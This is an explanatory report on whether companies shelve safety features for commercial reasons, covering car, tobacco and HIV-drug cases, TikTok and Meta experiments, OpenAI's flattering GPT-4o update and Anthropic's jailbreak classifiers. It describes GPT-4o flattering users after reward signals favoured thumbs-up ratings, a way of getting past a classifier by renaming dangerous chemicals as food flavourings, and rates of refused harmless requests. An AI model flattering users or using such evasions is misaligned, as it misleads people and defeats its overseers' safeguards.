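Competition authorities were willing to treat Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that it could review the deal because Microsoft had gained both the team and its know-how. It then cleared the deal on the grounds that Inflection was not a strong competitor. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but did not decide whether it harmed competition. The EU countries that had asked the Commission to investigate withdrew their requests after a court ruling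 limited its power to take such cases. Germany's competition authority concluded that Inflection did too little business in the country for it to review the deal.

These decisions make it harder for a firm to avoid review by hiring people instead of buying shares. They also show that a small start-up can fall outside an authority's powers or seem too weak to matter. A start-up with a promising safety technique and few customers would probably look weak by the same standard.

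Outsiders can't always tell what a buyer is paying for, which makes it hard to tell whether it is paying to remove a competitor. Nvidia will reportedly pay $6 billion in a licensing and hiring deal with Poolside, which develops AI models, but the reason for such a large licence fee isn't clear, according to a news item in The Information's *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*.

### Whether any developer has closed a safety company to protect a model

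There is no documented case of an AI developer buying a safety company and closing it to protect a model's sales.

Humanloop is the only one of the six cases in which a developer took on the team and the product then disappeared entirely. Businesses were paying for the platform, which suggests that it worked. Brad Adams, who led work on Anthropic's programming interface, said that the team's experience with AI tools and evaluation would help the company's safety work, according to Tech.co's *Anthropic Acquires Humanloop, Bids to Strengthen Enterprise Strategy*. No public evidence suggests that the product disappeared because of expected commercial loss.

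A developer might have a commercial motive to close a company that makes tools for evaluating AI applications, since these tools can help customers compare models and switch to a cheaper or safer one. But closing Humanloop would have done little to stop customers from comparing models, because Promptfoo offered free tests for many developers' models. Humanloop also helped businesses build applications that needed models like Anthropic's, so its closure could have reduced Anthropic's sales.

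The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that developers wouldn't do this. Bottan and Gautier flagged nine deals as possible killer acquisitions. If all nine were genuine and the screen missed none, 2.8% of purchases would be killer acquisitions. At that rate, the chance of finding none among six deals is about 84%. OpenAI also announced its purchase of Promptfoo only recently, in March 2026, and Gautier and Lamesch found that most closures came within a year of the purchase.

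## Court and enforcement records of safer products held back

Four cases from older industries, involving cars, cigarettes and HIV drugs, come close to showing that companies held back a safer product for commercial reasons, but the courts did not settle the companies' motives in every case.

### Smog controls on American cars

In the early 1950s, scientists identified cars as a main source of smog. American carmakers set up a joint research programme, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents and technical data on pollution controls. According to Judge Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the agreement also barred each company from publishing its development work or offering a finished device to the public unless all the others agreed.

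In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of delaying pollution controls from as early as 1953. Time reported that the suit concentrated on a "blow-by" device, which feeds unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors had developed the device, which cost the buyer $5 to $10 and was on all cars from the 1963 models. The Justice Department said the companies could have fitted the device a year earlier but had agreed to wait.

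The suit also alleged that the companies had agreed to limit what they would pay outsiders for patents. An outside inventor had few possible customers for a pollution device and would normally have sold it to the carmaker that wanted it most, but could not do so if the carmakers valued each patent jointly and insisted on the same terms for every carmaker. Outside inventors could also force the carmakers to install exhaust controls sooner than planned, because a 1960 California law made the controls compulsory once the state had approved two devices. According to the government, executives falsely said that fitting new exhaust controls to all 1966 models would be "technologically impossible", and gave way only because companies outside the industry had developed similar controls.

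The carmakers denied all of this. Chrysler argued that the suit would discourage the joint research that the government wanted. The objection was reasonable, since General Motors' device had reached every American car royalty-free.

No court decided who was right. Before the suit, a grand jury had investigated the companies for 18 months without bringing charges. The two sides negotiated for eight months and settled in October 1969. States and cities asked for a trial or an admission of liability, either of which would have helped them claim triple damages. The carmakers refused to settle on those terms, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970), and the judge approved the settlement without an admission. A revised version, the same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), barred the companies from agreeing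 to delay installation but still allowed joint research. It also required them to license, free of charge, the patents they had shared before the settlement.

The states and cities continued their own suits, and asked Real to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. By 1973 they had conceded that they would not try to prove any specific delay in developing the devices, or any conspiracy to stop other manufacturers from making them. But they still argued that the companies had delayed installing devices that already existed. They said the blow-by device could have gone into the 1960 models, but it reached California with the 1961 models and the rest of the country with the 1963 models.

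The concession therefore weakens the claim that the carmakers slowed research, but not the claim that they left a working device off their cars. Judge Real dismissed the suits even though he assumed, for the sake of argument, that the carmakers had agreed to delay installation. He reasoned that antitrust law protects competition, whereas smog was a public nuisance that came from the cars themselves. An appeals court dismissed suits by 22 states and other plaintiffs, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

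The California dates are probably the best evidence in the case. For two model years, the same companies sold cars with the device in California and without it elsewhere, so they already had it and knew how to install it. They may have wanted to try it in one state first, or thought smog was a Californian problem. The record doesn't show whether they held it back to save a few dollars per car.

### Cleaner diesel engines in Europe

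The evidence of an agreement is much stronger in a European case. On 8 July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition in diesel exhaust cleaning. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. All three companies admitted taking part.

Their diesel cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a bigger tank, which costs money and takes up space, or the driver has to refill it more often. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed at regular technical meetings on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and exchanged information on how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each company could therefore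 be confident that the others would not try to clean much better than the law required, although the Commission found that the technology to do so was available.

Competition could explain why the three companies needed an agreement to avoid exceeding the legal standard. Suppose that a larger tank costs €50 per car, and that the first company to fit one would gain €80 per car by attracting its rivals' customers. Each company then has a reason to fit one, but once all three have done so, none has an advantage and each is €50 worse off per car. Agreeing not to fit larger tanks saves them all that money. The companies may also have worried that if one of them showed what was possible, regulators would demand it of everyone.

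The replacement effect doesn't explain this agreement, because each company was protecting itself from the others' products, not its own. The agreement is also evidence that at least one company would otherwise have done what they all agreed not to do, because companies have little reason to make such an agreement if none of them would have acted anyway.

But the Commission didn't have to measure how much cleaner the cars would have been, because under European law an agreement to limit technical development can be illegal whatever its effects. The decision did not concern the software Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests. The Commission also accepted some of the companies' cooperation, such as a common design for the AdBlue filler neck, so Chrysler's point that joint work can be useful applies here too.

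### Liggett's safer cigarette

Liggett shelved a safer cigarette even though it was one of the smallest of the major American cigarette makers, and the replacement effect therefore gave it less reason to do so than it gave its rivals.

In the 1970s, Liggett's scientists added palladium and magnesium nitrate to tobacco to reduce the cancer-causing chemicals in the smoke. They called this the XA project. When they painted tar from the treated tobacco on the skin of mice, it caused far fewer tumours than ordinary tar. Liggett received a patent on the method in 1977 but never sold a cigarette made with it.

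James Mold, who had helped run the research, testified about it in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a smoker's lawsuit that went to trial in 1988. He said that company lawyers attended the project's meetings and collected the notes afterwards, and that management dropped the cigarette because selling it would have looked like an admission that Liggett's other brands were dangerous. Liggett answered that results in mice did not show that a cigarette was safer for people.

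If Mold was right, Liggett did shelve XA because it expected to lose money, but in lawsuits over cigarettes it had already sold. This may be the clearest example of a company shelving a safer design for fear that it would become evidence against an older one. The evidence that the technique worked is weaker, because nobody had shown that XA cigarettes caused less cancer in smokers, and showing it would have taken decades. There is also some evidence that XA would have sold poorly. In 2001 a sister company of Liggett launched Omni, which also used palladium, and few smokers bought it.

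Mold's account fits a wider pattern in the industry. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major cigarette companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades and had suppressed research. In one example, Philip Morris made two of its scientists, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, withdraw a paper on their early 1980s finding that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company closed their laboratory in 1984.

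That was burying, because Philip Morris withheld a finding about a harm. The XA project was mainly shelving, because the patent made the method public. Kessler's ruling is therefore strong evidence that cigarette companies hid what they knew, but weaker evidence that they had a safer cigarette ready to sell. She imposed no remedies on Liggett, which had broken with the other companies in the 1990s and begun cooperating with the authorities.

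### Gilead's two HIV drugs

The most detailed record concerns Gilead Sciences, which eventually released the safer product. Gilead has held exclusive rights to HIV medicines based on the compound tenofovir since 1991. Tenofovir doesn't work when swallowed, so Gilead developed TDF, a form that people can take as a pill. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved TDF in October 2001. It became a mainstay of HIV treatment, but it can damage the kidneys and bones.

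Gilead also had a back-up called TAF, another form of tenofovir, which it had designed to work at a lower dose. In November 2001, it applied to test TAF in people. In the 14-day trial, 20 participants took TAF and 10 took TDF. In 2004 Gilead announced that it had stopped developing TAF. It resumed work in 2010, began its first phase 3 trial of the drug in 2013 and received approval in November 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired.

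Patients who had taken TDF sued Gilead, claiming that the company could have had TAF on the market as early as 2006 and that they would have switched to it and avoided their injuries. They didn't claim that TDF was defective or that Gilead should have withdrawn it.

Justice Groban's opinion in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. The patients said that the small trial confirmed laboratory findings that TAF was as effective as TDF and less toxic. They said that Gilead stopped developing TAF because it would have taken sales from TDF, and that it timed the restart to move patients to a newly patented drug before generic versions of TDF arrived.

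Gilead said the trial had not shown TAF to be better than TDF. If it had, Gilead said, the company would have gone "all-in on TAF", because a superior drug would have attracted new patients and brought in an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013. A drug that was no better would only have replaced sales of TDF. Gilead said it came back to TAF in 2010 because people with HIV were living longer, and older patients are more vulnerable to bone loss and kidney problems.

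In both accounts, Gilead considered how many sales TAF would take from TDF, and Gilead's own explanation describes the replacement effect well. The dispute is mainly over whether Gilead knew in 2004 that TAF was safer.

Gilead could have afforded to continue, since it had more than $700 million in cash and similar assets at the end of 2003 and estimated the remaining cost at about $82 million to $100 million. But the project could still have been a bad bet. According to FDA figures that Groban cites, about a third of drugs in phase 2 go on to phase 3, and 25% to 30% of drugs in phase 3 go on to the next step, which implies an 8% to 10% chance of getting through both. At those odds, the expected value of the extra $1 billion was $80 million to $100 million, about what the work would cost. This calculation is rough, and TAF's chances were probably better than average because it delivers the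 same active substance as an approved drug. Still, it shows that a company with no wish to delay a safer drug could have hesitated.

The timing is stronger evidence against Gilead. After resuming work on TAF, it took about five years to win approval. At that pace, it would have finished around 2009 if it had continued in 2004. That is later than the patients claimed, but about six years before TAF arrived. Sales also followed the pattern that the patients said Gilead had planned. Revenue from TDF-based drugs peaked at $10.7 billion in 2016 and then fell each year, while revenue from TAF-based drugs rose each year and totaled $53.7 billion by the end of 2021. But any company with an approved replacement would want patients to switch before the old patent expired, so these sales don't show why Gilead stopped in 2004.

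When the FDA approved the first medicine containing TAF, it noted less kidney toxicity and smaller losses of bone density than with TDF, but larger increases in blood fats. TAF therefore worked, although it wasn't better for everyone, and the patients acknowledged that some people still prefer TDF.

No court weighed the evidence on what Gilead knew or why it stopped. Gilead had asked the trial court to end the case, arguing that a company can't be liable for a drug without a defect. For that argument, it didn't contest the patients' version of events. A California appeals court rejected the argument in 2024 and let the negligence claim continue, but threw out a separate claim that Gilead had fraudulently concealed information.

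### Why the California Supreme Court found no duty

On 3 August 2026, the California Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision six to one, ending the negligence claims of an estimated 24,000 patients (Stempel, 2026, *California Supreme Court Rules for Gilead*). The court held that a drug company has no duty of care to users of a non-defective drug when it decides whether and when to sell an allegedly safer one.

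California law normally requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others. Groban doubted that this extends to injuries from a product without a defect, but assumed for argument's sake that it might. He then asked whether drug development should be an exception. California courts decide this by considering how foreseeable the harm is and what effects liability would have. They consider a whole category of conduct, not just one company's behaviour, so the majority did not need to decide whether Gilead had delayed TAF for profit.

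On foreseeability, Groban reasoned that a company can't know from early trials that a new drug is safer than an old one, because rare or slow-to-appear side effects may emerge only in phase 3. Even after phase 3, the FDA might reject the drug, or a doctor might prefer the old one for a particular patient. Groban concluded that these uncertainties made the link between stopping development and a patient's injury too remote.

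The majority also worried about how companies would respond to liability. Drug makers routinely test back-ups in case their main candidate fails. If a promising early result created a duty to spend years and perhaps $100 million on further trials, they might test fewer back-ups. They might also delay the main drug until they had finished testing the alternatives, or spend money on small improvements instead of on diseases with no treatment. Juries would have to judge these choices years later, when everyone knew which drug had succeeded.

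Justice Evans dissented, objecting that the majority had decided a disputed question of fact without a trial. In Evans's view, a jury should decide whether Gilead knew that TAF was safer, since juries already deal with equally complicated evidence in asbestos and medical malpractice cases. A duty of care would not have made Gilead automatically liable, because the company could still have won by showing that it had a reasonable explanation for the delay, such as a more urgent medical need elsewhere.

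Evans also disagreed about incentives. The majority had relied on the patients' own statement that drug makers have "ample incentive" to release safer products. Evans considered those incentives weak when one company holds the patents on both the old drug and its replacement, because patients who need the medicine can't go to a competitor. FDA review doesn't solve this problem, since the agency can't approve a drug that a company hasn't submitted.

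Economic theory supports Evans on this point, because the replacement effect is strongest for a monopolist with no close rival. But liability can discourage testing, as the majority feared, and it is unclear which effect would be larger. Evans cites a 2013 study by the research organisation RAND, which found substantial social benefits and costs from lawsuits over drug safety but could not compare them.

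The majority's argument about knowledge is strong when the only human evidence is a two-week trial with 30 participants, but much weaker when a company has finished phase 3 and then waits. Evans complained that the ruling seemed to protect that company too.

### What the ruling leaves open

The law firm Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) identifies several questions that the court did not settle, including what happens if the safer drug already has good results from large trials, or even approval. The firm thinks future plaintiffs are most likely to test this limit, but that most of the majority's objections would still apply. Gibson Dunn represented industry groups that supported Gilead, so it had an interest in a broad reading of the ruling. It reports that six justices agreed on the result but only five on the reasoning.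 Chief Justice Guerrero would have required plaintiffs to show a defect in every such case against a manufacturer.

Patients can also still bring older kinds of claim, arguing that the drug on sale was badly designed because a better design was available, that the company failed to warn of a known risk, or that it misled the public. PrEP4All (2026), a patient group that criticised the ruling, also accuses Gilead of failing to adjust the dose of TDF in combination pills. Gilead was selling those pills, so the accusation is closer to an ordinary design claim than to a complaint about the delay of TAF.

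The court also didn't decide whether companies in other industries have a duty to release safer products. Groban warned that the patients' theory could make a carmaker liable for not introducing automatic emergency braking sooner, even if its cars met every safety standard. Evans replied that, unlike car buyers, these patients couldn't choose another manufacturer.

Any conclusion about AI developers is therefore an inference. Several of the majority's reasons would be weaker for software. A chatbot needs no regulator's approval before launch, and no doctor has to prescribe the new version. A developer can often try a change on a small share of its users and have results within weeks. If it leaves a working filter switched off, fewer uncertain steps lie between that decision and an injury than lay between Gilead's 2004 decision and a patient's kidney damage.

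Other reasons would apply just as well to AI developers, who also have to choose among many promising projects. Juries would judge those choices with hindsight, and the threat of liability could discourage internal tests. Users can switch chatbots more easily than HIV patients could switch drugs, which makes Evans's argument about monopoly less relevant. A court could plausibly reach either result. Someone injured by a chatbot might also have a simpler argument, that the product was defective without the filter, and the Gilead ruling doesn't prevent that.

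### What the four cases have in common

| Product | Did it work? | Did the company know? | Did expected commercial loss decide the matter? | Would the company otherwise have used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blow-by device | Yes | Yes, at least once California's cars had it | Alleged, never tried | Probably, since it was already in use in California |
| Better diesel cleaning | Yes | Yes | Probably, given the agreement | Probably by at least one company |
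| XA cigarette | In mice | It knew the mouse results | Yes, according to Mold | Unclear |
| TAF | Yes, for many patients | Disputed, never tried | Disputed, never tried | Probably sooner, if it knew |

The company had a promising technique in each of these cases. The facts are firmest in the diesel case, because the companies admitted them. Competitors acted together in that case, as they allegedly did over smog controls. Antitrust law forbids such agreements, but it rarely forbids one company to leave its own invention unused. Gilead acted alone, and the patients had to rely on a theory of negligence that no court outside this case had accepted. Court records therefore probably overstate how often shelving involves an agreement between rivals. An AI developer that switched off a safety technique to keep its users would normally be acting alone, so it would be less likely to face a case like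 those against the carmakers.

The cases also overrepresent techniques that turned out to work. Patients sued Gilead because TAF reached the market and proved safer for many of them. If it had failed in phase 3, nobody would have had a claim, and few people would remember that Gilead had stopped work on it in 2004. For every back-up that turns out well, there may be several that companies dropped for the same mixture of reasons but that would never have worked. Looking only at the successes makes the original decisions seem worse than they were.

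Other cases never come to light. The diesel agreement became public only through an informant, and Mold's testimony only through a lawsuit. People can't sue over a safer product if they don't know it exists. Companies also know that a court may read their files. Liggett's lawyers collected the meeting notes, and Gibson Dunn now advises drug companies that ordinary records of their scientific reasons for a delay will remain relevant in future disputes. Keeping such records can protect a company that had good reasons, but it also encourages managers to write down the scientific reasons and leave out the commercial ones.

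## Experiments that measure what safety features cost

Gilead had to estimate how many sales a safer drug would take from its existing one. A company that runs an app or a chatbot can measure a new safety feature's effect directly, with an A/B test. It gives the feature to randomly chosen users, leaves the rest with the old version, and compares how the two groups behave. Because chance decides who gets the feature, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the feature.

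A company can run the test before launch by giving the feature to a few people, or after launch by withholding it from a few people, called the holdout group.

The same test can help make a product safer or measure what the company loses by making it safer, depending on what the company counts. Suppose a video app tests a change to its ranking algorithm that shows fewer videos about self-harm in a row. The company can count how many of these videos each group sees to learn whether the change works, or count minutes of viewing to learn whether people watch less. Developers can measure a loss of quality in the same way, for example by checking whether people rate a chatbot's answers lower when they carry a text watermark. Companies often measure both the safety benefit and the loss, so what a company planned to do with the result is a better clue to which measurement mattered than the fact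 that it ran the test.

In a lawsuit, Kentucky accuses TikTok of having one such plan for its prompts encouraging teenagers to limit their time on the app. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the state alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. In the company's test, average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or about 1.4%. If Kentucky is right, TikTok accepted the prompts partly because they reduced use so little.

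### TikTok's holdout group

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending many similar videos in a row on subjects such as sadness or extreme dieting. TikTok reasoned that some videos are fine individually but "problematic if viewed in clusters", according to Engadget's *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment*. TikTok didn't mention that about 10% of its US users, roughly 15 million people, would go without the change. *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) describes a letter in which two US senators complained about this omission.

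The holdout group's existence became public in August 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a sealed 14-page internal review that TikTok wrote in March 2023. TikTok ran the test for up to a year to learn whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", or how reliably people return, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*.

The review concerned a 16-year-old from New York whom TikTok assigned to the holdout group in January 2022. He died by suicide the next month. TikTok's reviewers found that 73% of the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but didn't break TikTok's rules, and that almost 10% broke them. The withheld change was meant for the permitted videos, which do harm mainly in large numbers. TikTok's rules already barred the rule-breaking videos from everyone's feed, so the holdout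 test doesn't explain why he saw them. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the safer feed would have saved him.

The reviewers also explained why TikTok had left the protection off for some users, calling it "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily users and other core metrics (Carville, 2026, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*). This is unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive, but the motive was to measure a loss rather than avoid one, since TikTok had already given the safer feed to 90% of its users. The senators asked what the test had found, but the published reports don't include the answer. It is also unclear whether a large loss would have led TikTok to withdraw the change from everyone.

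The reviewers recommended shrinking the holdout group to less than 1% of users and ending the test after seven days. They noted that even 1% would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without an update.

TikTok probably didn't need 15 million people to learn whether the change worked. Suppose people watch for 100 minutes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 100 minutes. If the holdout group has n people and the other group is much larger, the margin of error on the difference between them is about

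1.96 × 100 ÷ √n minutes.

The company can measure a change in viewing to within about three seconds a day with 15 million people, and to within half a minute with 150,000. The larger group is useful mainly for measuring very small losses or for studying small groups of users separately.

The seven-day limit is harder to judge. People may stop using an upsetting app gradually, so a long test is more likely to show that a safer feed keeps them. A one-week test exposes the holdout group to less harm, but it could overstate the safety feature's cost.

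TikTok called the test routine and said it had since refined its methods. New York added the experiment to its own lawsuit against the company, and TikTok responded that a test may leave some users with "the original experience" but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). The two sides are using different baselines. The holdout group's feed was the same as before, but if the change worked, it was worse than the one TikTok could have given them.

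Companies have a good argument for running tests like this. They need to find out whether a safety feature works, and giving it to 90% of users immediately protects more people than waiting for complete evidence. According to Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures*, the senators accepted that companies test features for effectiveness but accused TikTok of "trying to put the price tag on safety". A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team told Bloomberg that such tests are common, but that the group left without the feature was too large and that TikTok should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos.

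New York also alleges that in 2023 TikTok gave a version of Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting recommendations, that did nothing to thousands of users who tried to turn it on, including teenagers. The state says TikTok then compared them with users of the working version to see how long they stayed and how advertising revenue changed (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). A product manager had objected that the tool was meant to give people control and that a placebo "completely conflicts with that". TikTok broadly denies New York's claims. Unlike the people in the earlier holdout group, these users had asked for a change, and if the allegation is true, TikTok let them believe they had it.

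### Meta's test of leaving Facebook

Placebos are useful in experiments because people who believe that something will help them often report feeling better. Meta ran into this problem with Project Mercury, a study it began in late 2019 with the survey firm Nielsen. Participants who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

Meta ended the project and didn't publish the result. The finding became public in November 2025 in a court filing by US school districts, which had obtained Meta's documents in discovery. According to the filing, Meta dismissed the result internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company, although a staff researcher insisted that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee feared that Meta's silence would resemble the conduct of tobacco companies, according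 to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the company stopped Project Mercury because its method was flawed. Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025) reports his view that the study showed only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. According to LegalReader, Stone also said that Mercury began with a pilot to see whether the researchers could overcome this effect of expectations, and that they couldn't.

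This is a reasonable scientific objection, since people know whether they have stopped using Facebook. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start but doesn't stop them from expecting different results. The objection is a weaker reason for keeping the result private, because Meta could have published it with a warning. Stone pointed out that earlier public studies of people leaving Facebook had found the same pattern. If so, outside researchers lost little by not seeing Meta's study, but the public didn't learn what Meta had found.

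The school districts also accuse Meta of telling Congress that it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. That statement could be accurate even if Mercury's findings were sound, because the reports on the study give no separate results for teenage girls.

Mercury is a possible case of burying but not of shelving, since Meta wasn't testing a safety feature it could have launched. The evidence about Meta's motive consists of passages its opponents chose from documents that weren't public when they filed.

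### The price of hiding likes

Another Meta project allows a closer look at how a measured loss can affect a decision. Project Daisy hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author, mainly to make teenagers less anxious about how their posts were doing. The former employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents about it in 2021, and Harvard's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)* analysed them in a working paper. Meta's tests produced these estimates, with margins of error in brackets:

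| Measure | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (±0.9) | −0.23% (±2.29) |
| Advertisements shown in the feed | −0.06% (±0.19) | −0.29% (±0.27) |
| Clicks on advertisements | −0.92% (±0.30) | −0.43% (±0.31) |

For a business with sales of $20 billion a year, the Instagram result would mean a loss of between $20 million and $380 million. The Facebook test ran only in Australia, which probably explains why its revenue estimate is so imprecise.

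Hiding likes made Instagram users care less about them, and teenagers on both platforms noticed benefits for themselves and others. But people found it harder to tell which posts were popular, and some used likes to decide what was worth reading.

Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram in March 2020. They admitted that this was a judgement call the findings didn't strongly support, but cited very positive reactions from policymakers, journalists and academics. They advised against launching it on Facebook, where teenagers were only about 5% of users and older people worried less about likes.

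Instagram didn't launch hidden likes on time. In a later document, staff weighed launching the feature with adjustments against blocking it because it had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021, 14 months late, and users had to switch it on. The company said some people had found hidden likes helpful and others annoying.

That explanation fits the test results, and giving users a choice is a sensible response to divided opinion. But it doesn't explain why Instagram left likes visible by default, the setting that would protect the most revenue. The DIGI paper concludes that Meta put commercial interests first. The documents partly support this. They show that staff treated lost revenue as a possible reason to block the feature, but not how much of the delay this concern caused.

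### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 had done well in the company's tests with users. OpenAI has explained how this could happen.

During one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI then tested the model on a small number of users, again measuring thumbs-up ratings, as well as preferences and patterns of use. High scores in the test reflected some of the same behaviour that training had rewarded, so the test was unlikely to catch a model that had learned to please people too much.

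The automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those OpenAI required before launch measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", mostly in its tone and style, but they didn't specifically report flattery. OpenAI had to weigh this vague warning against the good results, and it launched the model because the users who had tried it responded well.

This account is compatible with the one by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in which usage figures outweighed staff objections, but the two give different impressions of OpenAI's motive. OpenAI may have sincerely taken higher usage as a sign that the model was more helpful. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that this inference is unreliable, because flattery alone can make people want to come back.

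OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company was therefore willing to give up a version that people used more, at least once its faults were obvious. Its later retirement of GPT-4o is further evidence of this.

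OpenAI also promised to test for flattery before each launch and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. Under this rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. But managers must still decide how much a doubt should count against a measured gain, and OpenAI's announced changes don't set a weight for daily use.

### How Anthropic made a safeguard cheaper

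Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has measured the drawbacks of its Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that an early prototype worked well but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power.

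The improved system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The paper presents the system as practical, but a year later another Anthropic team wrote that the added computing and refusals had limited its "deployment viability".

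*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how that team redesigned the system in three steps. The older version checked requests and answers separately, so attackers could get past it by, for example, having Claude refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. The team replaced this with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The new classifier was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

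They then put a smaller model in front of it to check every conversation and pass on only the suspicious ones, about 10%. Finally, they replaced the smaller model with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers Claude has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe takes almost no extra computation. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that it would take about 377,000 operations for each word or piece of a word, compared with 8 billion for a separate small model.

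| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Smaller model added in front | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute a model uses. This fits the other figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the cost of the safeguard would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

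Measurements by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues imply that refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of requests with the older system to 0.05%, or one in 2,000, with the final one. They contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper, which makes the improvement look larger. The final system refuses slightly more than either of the intermediate ones. These rates include justified refusals, so wrongful refusals must be rarer. Wrongful refusals may be more common for scientists, because the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

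It is also uncertain whether the final system is safer than the older one. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have expected between three and four, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Still, the evidence suggests that Anthropic didn't save computing power by giving up protection.

Anthropic measured the final refusal rate by running the classifiers in the background on a month of real traffic, so it could count false alarms without leaving anyone unprotected. This method can't show whether people who get refusals stop using Claude. To find that out, a company would need to compare groups of users, as TikTok did.

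### Which costs engineers can reduce

Computing power is a poor reason to leave out a safeguard against weapons that uses only 1% of it. It was a better reason when the safeguard used 23.7%, although OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of its computing power to safety checks in some launches. Xie and colleagues likewise removed most of the loss of reasoning accuracy that their safety training had caused. Smaller losses of computing power and accuracy weaken the motive to shelve a technique. But these losses shrink only if someone keeps working on the technique, and a developer that gives up on a prototype because its losses are large may never learn how far they could have fallen.

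Lost engagement is hard to reduce without weakening the protection, more so than computing power. A classifier's protection doesn't come from the amount of computing power it uses, so engineers can reduce that amount and protect people just as well. But a break reminder protects people by getting them to stop. TikTok lost only a minute and a half of use per teenager per day to its time-limit prompts, but it would have lost more if the prompts had worked better.

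Some losses of engagement are side effects that a better design could avoid. An app can interrupt a run of sad videos with a funny one and keep the viewer watching, and Instagram could hide likes and point out popular posts in another way. But if people use a chatbot more because it flatters them, the developer can't remove the flattery and expect to keep all the extra use.

A company will also find this loss easier to accept if its rivals have to make the same changes. Meta recently settled with nearly every US state over young people's safety, agreeing to change its platforms and pay up to $18 billion. According to Claims Journal, $5.3 billion of that depends on whether TikTok and Snap commit to similar changes and make comparable payments. If they refuse, Meta will compete with less restricted apps but pay the states less.

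## Text watermarking at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI also had to consider what its rivals would do when it was deciding whether to watermark ChatGPT's text. It had a working prototype by late 2022 but didn't announce a watermark until October 2026, two months after a European law began to require one. By then, Google had been marking its chatbot's text for about two years.

### How a text watermark works

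A text watermark can hide a pattern in a model's choice of words because language models choose words partly at random. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software draws one word according to those probabilities. (The units are tokens, which can also be parts of words or punctuation marks.) A watermark replaces this random draw with one that only looks random.

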